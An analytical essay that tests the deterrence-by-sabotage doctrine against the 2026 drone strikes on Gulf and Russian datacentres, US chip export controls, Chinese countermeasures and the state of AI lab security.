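The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. Before dawn the next day, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services datacentres in the United Arab Emirates. According to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, a commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, this was the first use of physical force against public cloud infrastructure. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was also damaged. Amazon said a drone had landed nearby, according to Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data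 centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026), but an Iranian news agency claimed that Iran had aimed at the building.

The table lists the main attacks that year.

| Date | Target | Attacker | Reason given or suspected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Three Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Iran | To learn how they supported enemy forces |
| 11 March | Bank Sepah's datacentre in Tehran | Apparently the United States or Israel | The bank paid Iran's armed forces |
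| 1 April | Amazon in Bahrain | Iran | Probably revenge for assassinations |
| 2 April | Oracle in Dubai | Iran, according to its state media | Iran had named Oracle as a target |
| 6 April | Sharif University of Technology in Tehran | The United States and Israel | None given for this site |
| 21 July | Amazon in Bahrain | Iran | Revenge for an American strike, and Amazon's military work |
| October | Three Yandex datacentres in Russia | Ukraine | Retaliation for Russian strikes on Ukrainian datacentres |

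The dates for Bank Sepah, Oracle and the April strike on Amazon come from NDTV's *Why Iran’s drone strikes on data centres signal a new war frontier*. Iran's claim is the only evidence for the Oracle strike. The same was true of the July strike at first, and TechSpot found no independent confirmation of it in *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). Some weeks later, Goldman (2026) treated the July strike as fact in *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war*.

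### Whether AI development was the target

Iran's stated reasons for its strikes have little to do with the future of AI. In a statement quoted in Ynet News' *Iran claims strike on Amazon data center in Bahrain, threatens more attacks*, the Revolutionary Guard said one strike was punishment for assassinations. It called the July attack retaliation for an American strike on an unfinished nuclear power plant, and complained that Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence.

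RUSI suggests three motives for the March strikes. Iran may have wanted to frighten investors away from the Gulf and hurt American companies, to disrupt or learn about services that enemy forces might be using, and to make ordinary people feel the war by shutting down their banking and payment apps. RUSI thinks it very unlikely that Iran knew whether these buildings handled any military work.

Iran may still have cared about AI as a weapon already in use. The American military runs some of its work on AWS, including Anthropic's Claude for certain intelligence tasks, according to Fortune's *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). An attack meant to interrupt that work would be an ordinary act of war, like bombing a command post, rather than an attempt to prevent a future shift in power.

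Iran also threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a planned AI datacentre in Abu Dhabi whose backers include OpenAI. This is the nearest any government has come to openly threatening a large AI project. But Iran made the threat days after giving similar warnings to Apple, Intel, Meta and other American companies, which it accused of supporting military operations against it.

The strike on Sharif University is the best candidate for an attack on AI development. It badly damaged a centre whose staff had spent two years training AI models in Persian. Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning* quotes the university's president, Masoud Tajrishi, as saying that the enemy "did not want us to achieve AI technology". The United States and Israel gave no official reason for hitting Iran's main universities, though Israel had said it would attack alleged military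 infrastructure in academic institutions there, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026).

The attackers may have chosen the building because of its AI work, as Tajrishi says. But the campaign also hit a medical research institute and laboratories for photonics and satellites, and Iran's science minister said it had affected more than 30 universities. Iran was nowhere near a monopoly on superintelligence, and neither attacker had reason to fear one, so the strike is not evidence of how a state that did fear one would act.

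Yandex, often called Russia's Google, is a more important AI company and develops its own language models. But the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* describes the Ukrainian strikes as retaliation for Russian attacks on Ukraine's datacentres. Yandex's cloud services are also part of everyday Russian life, which is reason enough for an enemy at war to attack them.

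### What the attacks reveal about vulnerability

The attacks do support the doctrine's claim that datacentres are easy to damage. More than six months after the March strikes, Amazon's sites in the Emirates and Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026). OpenAI had not yet signed a lease for the Abu Dhabi complex. Iran may therefore have delayed some AI development without intending to.

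Wildeford and Delaney argued in 2025 that governments would regard missiles fired at datacentres as unacceptable. Since then Iran, Ukraine and Russia have attacked datacentres, and so has at least one of the United States and Israel. These attacks weaken that objection to deterrence by sabotage, because a government that wanted to bomb a rival's AI project could now point to precedents.

But these precedents all come from wars that had already begun. Iran was under bombardment when it attacked Amazon's sites in the Gulf, so it risked much less by escalating than China would by attacking a datacentre in Virginia during peacetime. Iran was also close enough to use cheap drones, which could not reach Virginia from China.

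### Chip controls and Chinese countermeasures

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. These controls have probably done more than any other measure to slow a rival, yet the ladder leaves them out. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss chip controls mainly as a way to keep chips from terrorists and small pariah states, but the United States has used them against China, the other AI superpower.

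Chinese companies have partly avoided the controls by renting Nvidia chips in datacentres abroad. Since 19 November 2026 the United States has required licences for advanced chips in datacentres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the time between its major models to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. That would add about six months to each model, which is the delay Delaney used as his threshold for serious sabotage, so a licensing rule might cause as much delay as the attacks he had in mind.

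A government that merely disliked the prospect of a Chinese lead might still impose chip controls, because they cost American companies sales but carry little risk of war. The controls therefore do not show that Washington would find such a lead intolerable. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said in September 2022 that the United States must maintain "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. That goal goes further than staying slightly ahead, but it concerns America's own position, while the doctrine is mainly about a state that has fallen behind and disables the leader.

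Washington has also been willing to relax the controls for money. In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip, which is much more powerful than the H20, to approved customers in China if the American government received 25% of the revenue. Supporters of such sales argue that they keep China dependent on American technology. Still, the government would probably not have agreed to these terms if it had expected the chips to help China gain a superintelligence monopoly.

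China's countermeasures have been economic too. In December 2024 it banned exports to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in electronics and weapons. In October 2025 it announced broad new controls on rare earths. After Trump and Xi met later that month, each government suspended some of its newest restrictions for a year. Each side eased off after the other showed how much harm it could do, which is a kind of deterrence, but the deal was about trade and neither side agreed to limit its AI development.

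In September 2025 China's internet regulator reportedly told large technology companies to stop buying an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. If China's leaders had expected an American superintelligence within a few years, they would probably have wanted every useful chip they could get. They seem to have cared more about reducing their dependence on Nvidia and creating demand for Chinese chips, which makes sense if they expect a long competition.

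### Exposed by neglect

Hendrycks and colleagues advise states not to harden their AI projects. The leading projects do remain exposed, but there is little sign that anyone has left them that way to reassure a rival. Philip Wray, who works for the insurer MSIG USA, told Goldman that datacentres are effectively giant warehouses full of expensive equipment and that not much can protect them from bombs and drones. Operators rely instead on moving work to another site when one fails.

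That works well for many cloud services, but less well for data that nobody has copied. *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) reported that some Amazon customers had lost data permanently. For an AI company with copies of its models, the harder task would be finding another cluster big enough to continue a huge training run.

Protection against hackers and disloyal employees is also incomplete. A 2025 report described in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* found that security at the leading laboratories had improved somewhat but remained "completely inadequate to withstand nation state attacks". Former insiders quoted in the report blamed a culture that put speed ahead of security. In June 2026, *AI Integrity* (2026) still recommended basics such as strict access controls, tamper-proof logs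 and programmes to detect insider threats. Two months later, another report called on the United States to designate AI as critical infrastructure, according to Johnson's *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (2026).

The attacks in the Gulf and Russia have given companies an ordinary reason to fortify their datacentres. Hendrycks and Khoja would infer hostile intentions from fortification if the owner also refused to negotiate. If companies do begin to fortify, the attacks will make fortification even weaker evidence of such intentions.

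Inspection has made even less progress. Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to let the other examine its AI datacentres. The models Chinese companies publish reveal little about whether people or AI systems designed them. The incident channel Trump and Xi agreed to set up gives neither side access to the other's research.

### Declared red lines

No government is known to have announced a level of AI development that it would use force to prevent. In September 2025, more than 200 scientists, former officials and other prominent people called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. They asked for common rules rather than threats of sabotage. As of December 2026, the United States and China had announced no agreement on such red lines.

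The clearest public threats against datacentres have come from Iran. The Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 technology sites in the region, including some owned by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. It also said it would punish these companies "much more severely" if assassinations of Iranians continued. Iran named its targets and one condition for attacking them, as a deterrent threat should, but the condition was unrelated to AI.

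The threat did not work well, either. The Guard itself said it attacked because the assassinations had continued after it gave a warning. The United States was bombing Iran again in July. One wartime case is not enough to predict how a Chinese threat would fare, but it shows that a state may fail to deter the United States even with proven means of attack, a published list of targets and a record of carrying out its threats.

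### What the record may be missing

The most successful covert sabotage would be missing from these accounts, as it would from accounts of attacks on nuclear programmes. Even a victim that discovered the sabotage might say nothing for fear of alarming investors and customers. AI may also be making intrusions harder to trace. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that it makes Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish.

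Suppose each act of sabotage has a 20% chance of becoming public within a few years, independently of the others. Three acts would then have about a 51% chance of all staying secret, and 20 acts about a 1% chance. If the 20% figure is roughly right, the lack of known cases is good evidence against a large campaign but little evidence against a few careful operations. If the chance of discovery were only 5%, 20 acts would have a 36% chance of all staying secret.

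Restraint is just as hard to interpret. China may have left American training runs alone because it feared retaliation, but that kind of deterrence would protect the leading project, which MAIM is supposed to discourage. Evidence that MAIM works would be a developer slowing down for fear of sabotage, and no leading American company or official is known to have given that reason for slowing down.

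Chinese leaders might also doubt that superintelligence is coming, or expect to catch up in time. Either belief is consistent with China copying American models and promoting its own chips without attacking American projects. Or the leaders might accept the doctrine's reasoning but think it is too early for sabotage, since Hendrycks and Khoja put the red line at fully automated research. In that case, the lack of attacks so far would be almost no evidence of what China would do once an American company crossed that line.

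The tighter chip rules may help show which of these explanations is right. If China falls a year or more behind, leaders who had relied on catching up should become more anxious, and might step up theft, press harder for limits on AI or consider sabotage. Leaders who never believed in superintelligence would have much less reason to change course. But the same rules also hurt China's ordinary AI industry, so an angry response would not by itself show that China fears American superintelligence.
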